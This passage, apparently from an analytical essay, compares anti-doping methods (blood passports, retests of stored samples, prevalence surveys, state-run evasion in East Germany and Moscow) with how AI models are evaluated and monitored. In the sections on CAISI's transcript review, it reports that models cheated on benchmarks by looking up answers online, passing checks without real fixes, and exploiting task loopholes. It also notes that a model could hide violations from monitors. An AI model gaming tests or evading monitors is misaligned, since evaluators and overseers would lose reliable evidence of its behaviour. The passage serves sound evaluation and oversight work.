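A change in these numbers also doesn't reliably show that the model has become worse. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how a service turned tokens into text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also seeks a cheap test that any customer could run, but it checks only whether the model's parameters are still the same. Learning more requires tracking the model's behaviour. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that companies using a model write down how it must behave, test each update by category of risk, and block updates that fail. Their exploratory tests on several model versions suggest that targeted tests can reveal a decline that overall scores miss.

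A behavioural record could use the same statistics as the blood passport. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 dangerous requests every month, and for a year the model complies with 2% of them. If nothing has changed, next month's figure should fall between about 0.4% and 3.6% with 99% probability. A jump to 6% would stand out, even if the evaluator would have accepted anything below 10% in a single test. This assumes the provider hasn't learned to recognise the requests, so the evaluator would need to replace some regularly with new ones of similar difficulty.

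### When each release is a new body

The blood passport works because an athlete has the same body from one test to the next. When a developer releases a new model, the old one's readings may be a poor guide to what is normal for the new one. In the haemoglobin example, starting without the earlier readings would return the range for the next reading to 121–179, and 158 would pass again. If the developer made the new model by lightly retraining the old one, the two should be more alike, and the earlier record would keep some value. But outsiders often don't know how much the model has changed.

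Change is also less suspicious in AI. An athlete's haemoglobin shouldn't jump without a reason, but customers pay developers for better models. A record of successive releases would therefore contain many flags with legitimate explanations. The record would be more informative if developers had to announce their changes, because an unannounced change would then need explaining. Athletes already have to tell testing officers about time at altitude and recent blood loss for the same reason.

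At present, outsiders often can't tell which version of a model they are testing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model developers disclose. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that customers can also call, and even its reports include some results from other internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. One researcher did the scoring and another audited the evidence, so some individual scores are open to argument, but they found the same gap at all nine companies.

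The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can record the code and later check that it still matches. Customers still have to trust the host to run the version it names. Chauvin and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that would remove the need for that trust, but one such proof takes several minutes to generate for a fairly small model.

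Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its capabilities or in how often it refuses requests, update its documentation when its behaviour drifts, and log any change to components such as the system prompt or safety filters. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. They concede that providers could keep a model's results steady on the official tests while its behaviour drifted elsewhere, much as riders kept their blood values within the limits.

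AI developers also have more control over their own testing than athletes do. WADA's *International Standard for Testing* bars an athlete's support staff, and anyone else with a conflict of interest, from helping to choose whom to test. An AI developer usually decides which version an evaluator receives and when. Every entry in a passport built from those tests could be accurate, and the passport could still omit the versions that would have had the worst results.

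Evaluators could avoid some of this by buying access like any other customer and choosing the test day themselves, as Chauvin and colleagues did. But six of the nine developers have terms that might prevent this. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI limit how customers can use their services to build or support competing products, and a cautious lawyer could read some of those clauses as covering an outside test. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect evaluators who test in good faith and in the public interest.

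## What is gained by keeping samples and testing them again years later?

Olympic athletes have lost far more medals to retests of stored samples than to tests done during the Games. *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, by Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, counts 14 medals from the summer Games of 2004, 2008 and 2012 affected by violations that officials found at the time, and 76 affected by violations found in later retests. But officials announced those later violations an average of 6.8 years after the Games, when a penalty had lost much of its force. AI evaluators can also keep old models and test records, and one US government body has already found cheating by searching its own test records.

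### How long a sample lasts

By default, laboratories don't keep samples for long. WADA's laboratory standard for 2027 requires them to keep a negative urine sample frozen for at least three months after reporting the result, and a positive or atypical one for at least six. Negative whole blood must be refrigerated for only a month. If nobody has asked for longer storage by then, and the laboratory doesn't want to pay for it, staff must either dispose of the sample or remove the athlete's identity and use it for research or quality checks. Once anonymous, a sample can't be used to bring a doping case against the athlete.

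A laboratory can store an identifiable sample for at most ten years. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) also requires officials to notify the athlete, or make a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. That limit was eight years until 2015. Officials who wait for the best possible method may therefore have too little time left to bring a case.

Under the Sport Integrity Commission's rules, which apply the Code in New Zealand, only WADA or the organisation that ordered the original test can order further analysis of a negative sample. Any other organisation with authority over the athlete needs permission from one of them. Whoever orders the extra storage or analysis pays for it, which gives a national agency with little money a defensible reason not to retest.

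An agency that wanted to protect its athletes could also let their samples expire. WADA's right to take possession of samples and laboratory data helps prevent this. WADA alone decides whether it has good cause, nobody can challenge that decision, and resisting the seizure can itself count as a doping violation.

WADA's testing standard requires every anti-doping organisation to have a written plan for storing samples. The plan should prioritise samples from medallists, record-breakers and athletes who did unexpectedly well, and from sports where better tests may be coming. An organisation that discards a sample from long-term storage without retesting it must record why.

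Laboratories may keep the instrument's full readings too. If chemists later identify a new drug, they can search those readings for it without thawing any urine. This is cheaper than a new analysis, but it can find only what the old instrument could detect.

### Beijing and London

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored every sample from its Games since Athens in 2004. It first retested Beijing's samples about six months after the 2008 Games, using a new blood test for CERA, a long-acting form of EPO. IOC (2017) lists five violations from that round and 60 more from a much larger round in 2016. The IOC also began retesting London's samples before the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which the IOC helped to set up, took over the London retests in 2018 and continued until the eight-year limit for those samples ran out in 2020.

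| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests during the Games | 4,800 | about 5,000 |
| Samples retested | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by retesting | 65 | 73 |
| Medal-winning results affected | 43 | 28 |

The last row uses Kolliari-Turner and colleagues' count, which stops in 2020 and treats a team as one result. The ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) gives a final London total of 31 medals withdrawn and 46 reallocated. More medals were reallocated than withdrawn because, when a gold medallist is disqualified, the silver medallist can move up to gold, the bronze medallist to silver and the fourth-placed athlete to bronze.

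Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 64 of London's 73 violations. Russia had 21, more than any other country, though after McLaren's investigation the IOC had ordered every Russian sample from London to be examined.

Retesting the London samples found far fewer violations per sample once the riskiest ones were done. By August 2017 the IOC had selected 492 London samples for retesting. German Sport University Cologne reports that the two Games had produced 111 violations by then. Beijing accounted for 65, which leaves 46 for London, or about one for every 11 samples. The remaining 2,200 or so London samples yielded 27 more violations, or about one in 80.

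### Why the same urine gave a different answer

The body turns a steroid into several breakdown products, or *metabolites*, and clears some much faster than others. Most of London's retest cases came from a method that detects long-lasting metabolites. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow laboratory, co-wrote one of the papers behind it.

How far back a test can detect a drug depends partly on which metabolite it looks for. In an invented example, one metabolite starts at 1,000 times the smallest amount an instrument can detect and halves every day, so it becomes undetectable after 10 days. Another starts at only 50 times that amount but halves every five days, so it remains detectable for 28 days. Making the instrument ten times more sensitive would add three days for the first metabolite and 17 for the second.

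An athlete who stopped taking the drug two weeks before the Games would pass the old test and fail the new one. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues think the athletes caught by retests had timed their last doses to suit the tests of the day. Nine in ten of the 142 athletes caught by IOC retests had traces of steroids in their samples, and two old steroids, stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, made up 79% of all the substances detected. These athletes didn't need a designer drug because they knew roughly how long the existing tests could detect a steroid after the last dose, but they couldn't know how long future tests would be able to detect it.

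A retest finds more only if the tests have improved. The laboratory at the Rio Games already had the long-lasting-metabolite method, according to ITA (2023), so there was less for retests to find. In January 2026, the Lethbridge Herald's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) reported that seven athletes from Rio, including one bronze medallist, had tested positive. ITA (2026) attributed most of these positives to further technical advances.

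### What athletes lose by waiting

The rightful winners bear much of the harm from delay. One athlete received his Olympic gold nine years late, from an official in an airport food court. Since 2018 the IOC has offered better settings, including a ceremony at the next Games, but it can't hand over the sponsorship that the original winner earned in the meantime. It also waits until all appeals have ended before it reallocates a medal. Some critics object that retesting makes the results of live sport provisional, which is a good reason to retest sooner but seems a weak one for letting a known doper keep the medal.

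Selective retesting has a drawback too. The IOC kept its detailed plan for retesting the Beijing and London samples secret because it thought the information would help cheats. It said only that it had focused on successful athletes and on sports and groups with a higher risk of doping. This is a sensible way to find dopers with a limited budget, but outsiders can't use the results to compare countries or estimate how many athletes doped. They also can't check whether the IOC spared anyone.

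A retest is impossible if someone has thrown the sample away, as the Moscow laboratory did with samples that WADA had told it to keep. Other samples are lost because long-term storage isn't standard at continental championships, where the sport's international federation would have to pay for it.

### Does a later test deter anyone?

If the first test catches 10% of dopers and a retest catches 30% of the rest, the two together catch 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 37%. Retesting therefore nearly quadruples a doper's chance of being caught, but athletes also care about when the punishment comes.

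Suppose that doping earns an athlete $100,000 in prizes and sponsorship unless the first test catches it, which happens 10% of the time, and that getting caught costs $300,000 in lost earnings. Without retesting, the expected profit from doping is 0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $300,000, or $60,000. The table adds a retest under different assumptions. When the retest is delayed, the athlete discounts the future loss at 10% a year, dividing it by 1.1 for each year of delay.

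| Retesting | Expected profit from doping |
| --- | --- |
| None | $60,000 |
| Catches 30% of the rest, penalty at once | −$21,000 |
| Same, but the penalty comes after seven years | $18,000 |
| Same, but the athlete has retired and loses only $50,000 | $53,000 |

Retesting would make doping not worth the risk if the penalty were immediate, but a penalty seven years later is too late to outweigh the gain, and it hardly matters to someone who plans to retire soon. With these numbers, a retest has to come within about three years to remove the gain. Retesting active athletes first is therefore a good policy. The IOC wanted to keep athletes who had doped in Beijing and London from competing in Rio, and before the 2024 Paris Games the ITA retested Rio samples from athletes who were still competing.

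The record so far gives little sign that stored samples deter doping, and some researchers conclude that they don't deter much. The IOC had announced its storage policy before Athens and had caught two Beijing medallists by 2009, yet retests caught 28 medallists from London. But when the London Games began, retests of Beijing samples had led to only five sanctions, all from a test for one drug, so a steroid user had little reason to worry. Athletes preparing for the Tokyo Games, held in 2021, were the first to spend a whole Olympic cycle knowing about the mass retests of 2016. Officials can retest their samples until 2031.

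For Tokyo, the IOC also set aside $5 million to store samples from the months before the Games. These may be more useful than samples from the Games, because steroid users mostly take the drugs while training.

### What an AI evaluator would need to keep

The closest thing to a frozen urine sample is a copy of a model's *weights*, the trained parameters that determine how it responds. An evaluator who has the weights can give an old model a test developed after the model's release.

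A test transcript is more like a laboratory's stored instrument readings than a stored sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a transcript as a log of the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its use of software tools and the results. An evaluator can search a transcript for something nobody looked for the first time, which a score alone doesn't allow, but neither record shows how the model would have handled a different task.

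The evaluator also needs the settings, such as the system prompt, the available tools and whether the model could use the internet. Without them, a different result on a retest might come from a different setup.

Developers have a better case for keeping test transcripts indefinitely than for keeping logs of ordinary use. Those logs would show how the model behaved outside a test, but they contain users' conversations. Athletes know that officials may store and reanalyse their samples, while someone who asks a chatbot about an illness doesn't expect an evaluator to read the exchange eight years later.

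### CAISI searches its old transcripts

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that it had searched for cheating in transcripts from its past tests of coding and hacking ability, which it had collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman, who presented the work, say that a model cheats when it exploits a mismatch between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, so that success no longer shows the intended skill.

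CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Sport likewise holds athletes responsible for whatever is in their samples, regardless of intent.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received the transcript, the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently worked.

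| Test | What the model did | Share of transcripts, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the automatic check without a proper repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the target without using the flaw | 4.8% |

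These are minimum figures, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. On three of the four lines, cheating barely affected the average score, but it could still affect comparisons between models. For example, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved Cybench puzzles by finding the answers online. The problem was more serious on CVE-Bench, where CAISI's results cover only 15 tasks. One task with a loophole can account for almost seven percentage points, and several models found the same loopholes.

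CAISI also found many failed attempts. Every model it checked had tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle. None ever guessed right, so no one could have seen these attempts from the scores alone.

CAISI's testing was partly at fault. It hadn't told models not to look up Cybench answers, and it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned of this difference from transcripts the others had posted. Old records can therefore expose a badly run test as well as a cheating model, which may make some evaluators less willing to keep them.

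CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators review transcripts with AI help, close loopholes, tell models the rules and enforce them. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits hacking tests to approved websites. It also wants benchmark designers to specify what a model may use, so that different evaluators run the same test.

CAISI also recommends sharing transcripts, or a representative sample if the questions have to stay secret. SWE-bench already publishes logs from the entries on its leaderboard. When users discovered that models could find later fixes in a project's version history, outsiders checked those logs to see how far this had affected the rankings, without needing the developers' permission or a new run of the test. CAISI doesn't say how long evaluators should keep transcripts, though a loophole can take years to be discovered.

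### Who holds the only copy?

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That could be much longer than sport's ten-year limit on retesting samples. But the promise doesn't cover test transcripts or give outside evaluators a right to run the old models.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of systems such as software that screens job applicants will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. Those rules don't require them to keep old model weights.

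A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. Unlike urine samples, weights don't degrade or run out, and an evaluator can copy them and run the same test a thousand times. If the old software and settings are kept too, the stored model should behave very much as it did on release.

Independent custody is harder to arrange for AI models than for urine samples. A testing officer takes both bottles of an athlete's urine away, and the athlete never gets them back. An AI developer normally keeps the weights and gives an evaluator temporary access, so the company under suspicion may hold the only copy. It could delete the model or supply a slightly different one for the retest. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights.

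Evaluators can partly solve this for other models by recording a version code like Replicate's at the time of the original test, then using it to check a model the developer hands over years later. This works only if someone has checked that the code belonged to the model that took the test, and it doesn't stop the developer from deleting the weights. To guard against deletion, an independent organisation would have to hold a copy, and developers will resist that because a thief could run the model from that copy.

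An AI retest could come sooner than an Olympic one, because searching old transcripts requires a better reviewer or a newly discovered loophole rather than years of progress in chemistry. Speed matters because a developer may replace a model within months and earn most of its money from it before anyone looks again. However, the developer will usually be selling its next model by then, so it has more to lose from a late finding than a retired athlete does.

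## How much doping do the tests catch?

Laboratories found banned substances in 0.78% of the samples they analysed worldwide in 2024, according to WADA figures quoted in the *Activity Report 2025* (2026) of AFLD, the French anti-doping agency. Independent estimates of how many elite athletes dope range from about 10% to more than 50%. Researchers still disagree about which to believe, but most of the estimates imply that a single test misses the great majority of dopers.

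The positive rate has been falling. In 2018, laboratories reported 2,774 positives from 263,519 samples, or 1.05%, according to WADA (2020). WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2024) reports 256,770 samples for 2022. The number of samples rose by 12.5% in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, and by 3.2% in 2024, according to Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*. That makes about 298,000 samples in 2024, with roughly 2,300 positives, or about 0.8%. Because the number of positives fell as well as the rate, extra tests of low-risk athletes cannot alone explain the decline.

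According to *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026), only about 60% of positive tests lead to a sanction. Some athletes who test positive, for example, have medical permission to use the drug.

### Asking athletes without exposing them

An athlete who admits doping risks a ban, so asking directly will produce too few admissions. In 2011 a team led by the psychologist Rolf Ulrich, working for WADA, surveyed athletes in a way that gave them some protection. Each athlete privately thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. Athletes answered on a tablet that recorded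 only "yes" or "no", so nobody else could tell which question they had answered.

About a third of athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should say yes. If *d* is the share who doped, the share of yes answers should be

(1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × *d*).

If 46% of athletes say yes, for example, *d* is about 44%. The protection is only partial, because if athletes answer honestly, a doper says yes five times in six and a clean athlete one time in six. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that the athlete doped by five, though it would hardly prove a doping case.

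*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) reports surveys of 1,203 athletes at the athletics world championships in Daegu, South Korea, and 964 at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, which covered many sports. More than 90% of the athletes approached agreed to take part. The paper estimates that 43.6% of athletes at Daegu (95% range 39.4–47.9%) and 57.1% at Doha (52.4–61.8%) had doped in the past year. After allowing for various kinds of wrong answer, the researchers concluded that "at least" 30% and 45% had doped. Drug tests at the same events were positive 0.5% and 3.6% of the time, according to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017).

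The results took six years to appear in a journal. According to Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA's director general told a British parliamentary committee that a confidentiality agreement had allowed athletics' international federation to block publication. The committee then published the study. The federation had an obvious interest in the results and should never have had the power to block their publication.

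### The same athletes, a different answer

The athletes at Daegu took a second survey, and so did a separate group of 954 at Doha. It listed five statements: four about birthdays, each with an even chance of being true, and an admission of doping in the past year. Athletes reported only how many were true, choosing from "0 or 5", 1, 2, 3 and 4.

In *Hidden figures* (2022), Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues used these counts to estimate that 21.2% of athletes had doped at Daegu and 10.6% at Doha. The 95% ranges are wide, at 9.7–32.7% for Daegu and 1.8–19.4% for Doha. Petróczi also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

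Many athletes plainly gave wrong counts. If everyone answered honestly, 6.25% of answers (one in 16) should be "0 or 5", however common doping is. At Daegu the share was 12.8%. If "0 or 5" counts as zero, athletes also reported only 1.80 true statements on average, when the birthday statements alone should have produced two. Taken at face value, that average implies a negative doping rate.

Any estimate from the counts therefore depends on why the counts were low. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes, 32% at Daegu, ignored the statements and picked one of the three lowest options at random. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, a 2023 reply by Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, instead assumes that athletes failed to count some true statements, either on purpose or because they had to keep the total in their heads. Their model produces much higher estimates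 from the same counts, and they regard its doping figures as lower limits.

| | Counts, Petróczi's model | Counts, Ulrich's model | Birthday-or-doping question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doping, Daegu | 21.2% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Doping, Doha | 10.6% | 39.9% | 57.1% |
| Supplement use, Doha | 8.6% | 55.3% | 70.1% |

The counts can't show which model is right, because both models fit them about equally badly. On a standard measure of misfit, Petróczi's model scores 54.9 across the three sets of answers and Ulrich's scores 51.9. A statistician would normally reject a model that scored above about 6 on one set, and both models exceed that on all three.

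The supplement question is more useful because other research gives some idea of the right answer. Earlier studies of elite athletes put supplement use at around 70%, so 8.6% is very hard to believe. Petróczi and colleagues suggest that athletes may have misunderstood the question, which covered only herbal, mineral and vitamin products. But they also found that about 37% of athletes selected for drug tests had declared taking supplements in just the previous few days.

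Petróczi and colleagues cite a study of British club athletes by James and colleagues, in which the birthday-or-doping question put past-year doping at 55.4% and the counting method put it at 12.8%. It would be surprising if more than half of British club athletes doped.

One possible explanation is missing birth records. Officials often enter 1 January when nobody recorded an exact date of birth, and anyone who thinks of a person with that birthday has to answer yes to the birthday question. This could inflate the doping estimate, but only if many athletes thought of such a person. If 21.2% really doped at Daegu, more than a fifth of athletes would have had to think of someone born on 1 January to produce an estimate of 43.6%. If 10.6% really doped at Doha, about two-fifths would have had to.

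Careless answers could also have distorted the estimates. If everybody answered at random, half would say yes and the estimate would be 50%. But to raise the Daegu estimate from 21.2% to 43.6%, more than three-quarters of athletes would have had to answer at random, and random answers alone could not produce Doha's 57.1%. Several errors could have combined, so we can't be very confident that either survey's estimate is accurate to within ten percentage points.

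Sagoe and colleagues, who include Petróczi, pooled 34 studies that used indirect questions of this kind. From the studies covering several sports, they estimate that 14.1% of competitive athletes had doped in the past year (95% range 8.9–21.1%). Many of these athletes competed below international level and most of the studies were European, so the rate among elite athletes could be higher or lower. Fewer than half of the studies checked whether participants had followed the instructions, and in those that did, an average of 29% had not.

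### What the blood showed

Blood samples can be used to estimate doping without relying on athletes' honesty. At Daegu and at the 2013 world championships in Moscow, officials took blood from nearly every athlete. Researchers combined seven measurements from each athlete into a score, then compared the spread of scores with what they would expect from clean athletes and from athletes taking small doses of EPO. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes at Daegu were blood doping (95% range 14–22%) and 15% at Moscow (12–19%).

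Petróczi and colleagues see the 18% as support for their 21.2%, but the match is weaker than it looks because the blood estimate covers only blood doping in endurance events. It leaves out all sprinters, and distance runners who used only steroids. The estimate also depends on assumptions about what clean blood looks like. The researchers who made it had no records of who had trained at altitude before Daegu, so they had to assume what proportion of athletes had.

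The drop from 18% to 15% is within the margin of error. The Moscow laboratory analysed the 2013 samples, which is another reason not to conclude much from the drop.

### From a positive rate to a catch rate

If 15% of the athletes tested are doping and 1% of tests are positive, a test catches only about 7% of the dopers (1 ÷ 15), even if every positive is a real doper. The same calculation gives very different results for the two 2011 events.

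| | Positive tests | Estimated past-year dopers | Share of them a test catches, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daegu, counts | 0.5% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Daegu, birthday-or-doping question | 0.5% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| Doha, counts | 3.6% | 10.6% | 34% |
| Doha, birthday-or-doping question | 3.6% | 57.1% | 6.3% |

These figures use Petróczi's model for the counts and assume that tested athletes doped as often as surveyed athletes. If officials were good at picking suspicious athletes, the true catch rates were even lower. But the surveys asked about doping over a whole year, so some of the "missed" dopers had nothing left in their bodies to find.

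A doper also gets tested more than once. The ITA collected more than 44,400 samples from over 17,200 athletes in 2024, or about 2.6 each, according to ITA's *Annual Activity Report 2024*. In swimming and other aquatic sports, World Aquatics reports 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes in 2025, about three each. (Officials sometimes take blood and urine at the same visit, so the number of separate tests is lower.)

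Repeated testing helps more when each test gives every doper a new chance of being caught. The table compares two invented groups of dopers who take three tests a year. A single test catches 6.7% of the dopers in each group.

| | One test | One year | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every doper has the same chance each time | 6.7% | 19% | 87% |
| One in ten is careless, and the rest never get caught | 6.7% | 9.6% | 10% |

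The careless dopers in the second row have a two-thirds chance of failing each test, so nearly all of them are caught within a year and further tests catch nobody. Real dopers are probably somewhere in between, but the athletes with the best advice will be closer to the second row. We therefore can't conclude from a low catch rate per test that most dopers finish their careers uncaught, or from a long record of clean tests that an athlete never doped.

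The share of samples that test positive is easy to confuse with the share of athletes sanctioned. Sagoe and colleagues say that sports bodies sanction about 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes a year, but they appear to get this from the 1% of samples that test positive. At 2.6 samples per athlete, the share of athletes sanctioned could be more than twice as high.

### Few dopers, weak tests or bad timing?

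Weightlifting had 28 positives in 2023, 14 in 2024 and seven in 2025, according to IWF (2026), the sport's international federation. The decline could mean that fewer lifters doped, that the tests missed more of those who did (perhaps because they changed drugs), or that officials tested them at the wrong time.

Comparing countries raises the same problem. In 2024, India's national agency found 260 positives in 7,113 samples, or 3.7% (Dawn, *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year*, 2025). China had 43 in 24,214, or 0.2% (Srivastava, *India tops world body's doping numbers again*, 2025). India may have more dopers, but its testers may also be better at choosing whom to test, or its dopers may be worse at hiding it.

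Judging whether few athletes dope requires an estimate of doping that doesn't use the test results. At Daegu, even the bottom of the lower survey's range, 9.7%, is about 19 times the share of tests that were positive, and the blood estimate is higher. Doha is less clear, because the lower range there starts at 1.8%, below the share of tests that were positive.

Retesting stored samples can reveal doping that the original tests missed. Most of the Beijing samples that later tested positive had passed the first time, so a shortage of dopers can't explain those passes. Experiments on volunteers, such as those using small doses of EPO, directly measure how often the tests detect doping, at least at the doses the researchers chose. If the methods work in experiments but a laboratory still reports few positives, blind samples can show whether the laboratory's own work is the reason.

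If tests miss doping because of bad timing, tests at events should give different results from unannounced tests of similar athletes in training. At the Paris Olympics, the ITA tested 4,150 athletes and had found only five positives by that September, according to Franceinfo's *Paris 2024 : 39% des sportifs ont été contrôlés pendant les Jeux olympiques* (2024). The athletes knew when the Games were and had time to stop taking anything detectable. Aquatic sports took 76% of their 2025 samples out of competition, and weightlifting took 46%. Better lab analysis can also make up for bad timing, as it did in the Olympic retests.

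A low positive rate can also mean that testing deters doping. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* reports a survey in which admitted doping was no more common in sports that USADA considers high-risk than in others. Athletes in those sports face the most tests, which may have discouraged them from doping. They may also have been less willing to admit it.

For elite athletics in 2011, the evidence is fairly strong that many athletes doped and that tests at the championships caught very few of them. There is no equally good estimate for today. Ulrich and colleagues say their 2023 analysis doesn't address current doping, and they want the survey repeated.

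### A low flag rate in AI monitoring

Suppose a developer's monitor checks a million sessions in which an AI agent works for customers. It flags 1,000 of them, and all 1,000 are real violations. That 0.1% rate doesn't show how many violations the monitor missed. It might have caught almost all of them or only one in twenty.

The developer can find out more by having people read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed. If they read 3,000 and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the passed sessions contain a violation. That would mean the monitor missed at most about 1,000 violations and caught at least half. If they find 60, it probably missed about 20,000 and caught about 5%, even though its own report would be the same in both cases.

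Rarer violations require much larger samples. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one passed session in 100,000 contains a violation, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 passed sessions and find no violations. They would also have to recognise any violation they read, and the estimate will be too low if a model hides its behaviour well enough to fool both the monitor and the reviewers. An evaluator could plant violations to measure the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of violation it has thought of.

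A school could apply Ulrich's approach to AI-written essays by asking students about their AI use in a way that protects them, then comparing the answers with the share of essays its detector flags. With about 1,200 students, the margin of error would be four or five percentage points if they followed the instructions. The school should also include a question whose answer it roughly knows, because the question about supplements provided much of the reason to doubt the lower estimate from Doha.

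## What happened when doping laboratories helped athletes avoid detection?

The laboratories at Kreischa in East Germany and in Moscow were internationally accredited and good at finding steroids in urine. Their governments used that skill to protect doped athletes. East Germany mostly used its laboratory to find out which athletes would fail a test abroad. Russia also had its laboratory hide positive results.

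### East Germany's departure control

In October 1974 a commission of East Germany's ruling party approved a secret plan that put all doping under central control and ordered research into avoiding detection. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) describes the programme using more than 150 documents that survived the state's collapse. Doctors doped over 2,000 athletes a year who were preparing for international competitions, as well as many juniors. *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* ("State doping in East German elite sport"; Spitzer and Bley, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 15,000 athletes were doped in total. Most were minors, and coaches often told them the pills were vitamins.

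The laboratory at Kreischa, near Dresden, was accredited by the IOC, but Franke and Berendonk conclude that its main use was to help East German athletes avoid detection. In 1977 the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive at a competition abroad. From then on, every athlete had to give a urine sample a few days before leaving for a competition with doping controls, a system officials called *Ausreisekontrolle*, or departure control. The laboratory phoned the results in code to Manfred Höppner, deputy head of the sports medical service. Athletes who tested positive stayed at home, and officials usually blamed their absence on an injury.

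Suppose a team has 100 doped athletes and the test at the competition would find the drug in 30 of them. If the team's own laboratory runs the same test a few days earlier, those 30 stay at home. The other 70 travel with too little of the drug in their urine for the test to detect, and the amount keeps falling, so the organisers catch nobody. The second test misses the same people as the first because both use the same chemistry. If their errors were independent, the second would catch 21 of the 70. When a team screens its athletes this way, a pass at the competition is no evidence of innocence, even though the test would catch 30% of dopers who hadn't checked first.

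Conte had to buy his private tests from a commercial laboratory, while East Germany had the advantage of owning an official one. Its secret police, the Stasi, also spied on foreign research institutions that were developing new tests, to keep up with competitors' methods. AI developers get a preview of their results, similar to Conte's, when they test several variants of a model before releasing one.

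Even an honest laboratory would have missed some of the doping. Doctors gave athletes testosterone in the last weeks before a competition because there was no official test for it until the early 1980s. The 1980 Moscow Olympics produced no positive tests. When a West German laboratory later analysed leftover urine from those Games, 7.1% of the women's samples had a hormone ratio that pointed to testosterone doping.

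Records used to run the doping system later helped expose it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *German Steroid Scandal Unfolds Rapidly* (1990), the magazine Stern paid a substantial sum for confidential documents from the Kreischa laboratory. Franke and Berendonk report that Höppner himself sold Stern some of the most incriminating papers. Spitzer and Bley write that German prosecutors charged 67 people from 1998 onwards and won 49 convictions, but that only 17 of those led to prison sentences, all suspended.

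### How positives disappeared in Moscow

The Moscow laboratory also tested athletes before they travelled. Ahead of the 2012 London Olympics, its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, sorted Russian athletes into red, yellow and green groups. Red meant the athlete would fail a test in London and should stay at home. Yellow meant traces remained but should be gone by the Games. McLaren obtained a list of 46 athletes from these tests, 11 of whom won medals in London.

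The laboratories' help protected athletes only against the tests in use at the time. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) identified 78 athletes on the London lists, including 15 medallists. By December 2016, ten of those medallists had lost their medals.

For tests inside Russia, the sports ministry had a more direct method, which McLaren calls the "disappearing positive". When a first analysis suggested doping, the laboratory stopped work on the sample and sent its number, with the athlete's sex and sport, to a go-between, who got the athlete's name from Russia's national anti-doping agency. The deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, then consulted coaches and sports officials and sent back an order. "Quarantine" meant that the laboratory should finish the analysis normally, and "save" meant that it should report the sample as negative and alter its own records to match.

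Nagornykh tended to save medallists and promising athletes. Unpromising Russians and nearly all foreigners went through the normal process. According to the emails, though, the minister himself, Vitaly Mutko, decided to save at least one foreign footballer in the Russian league.

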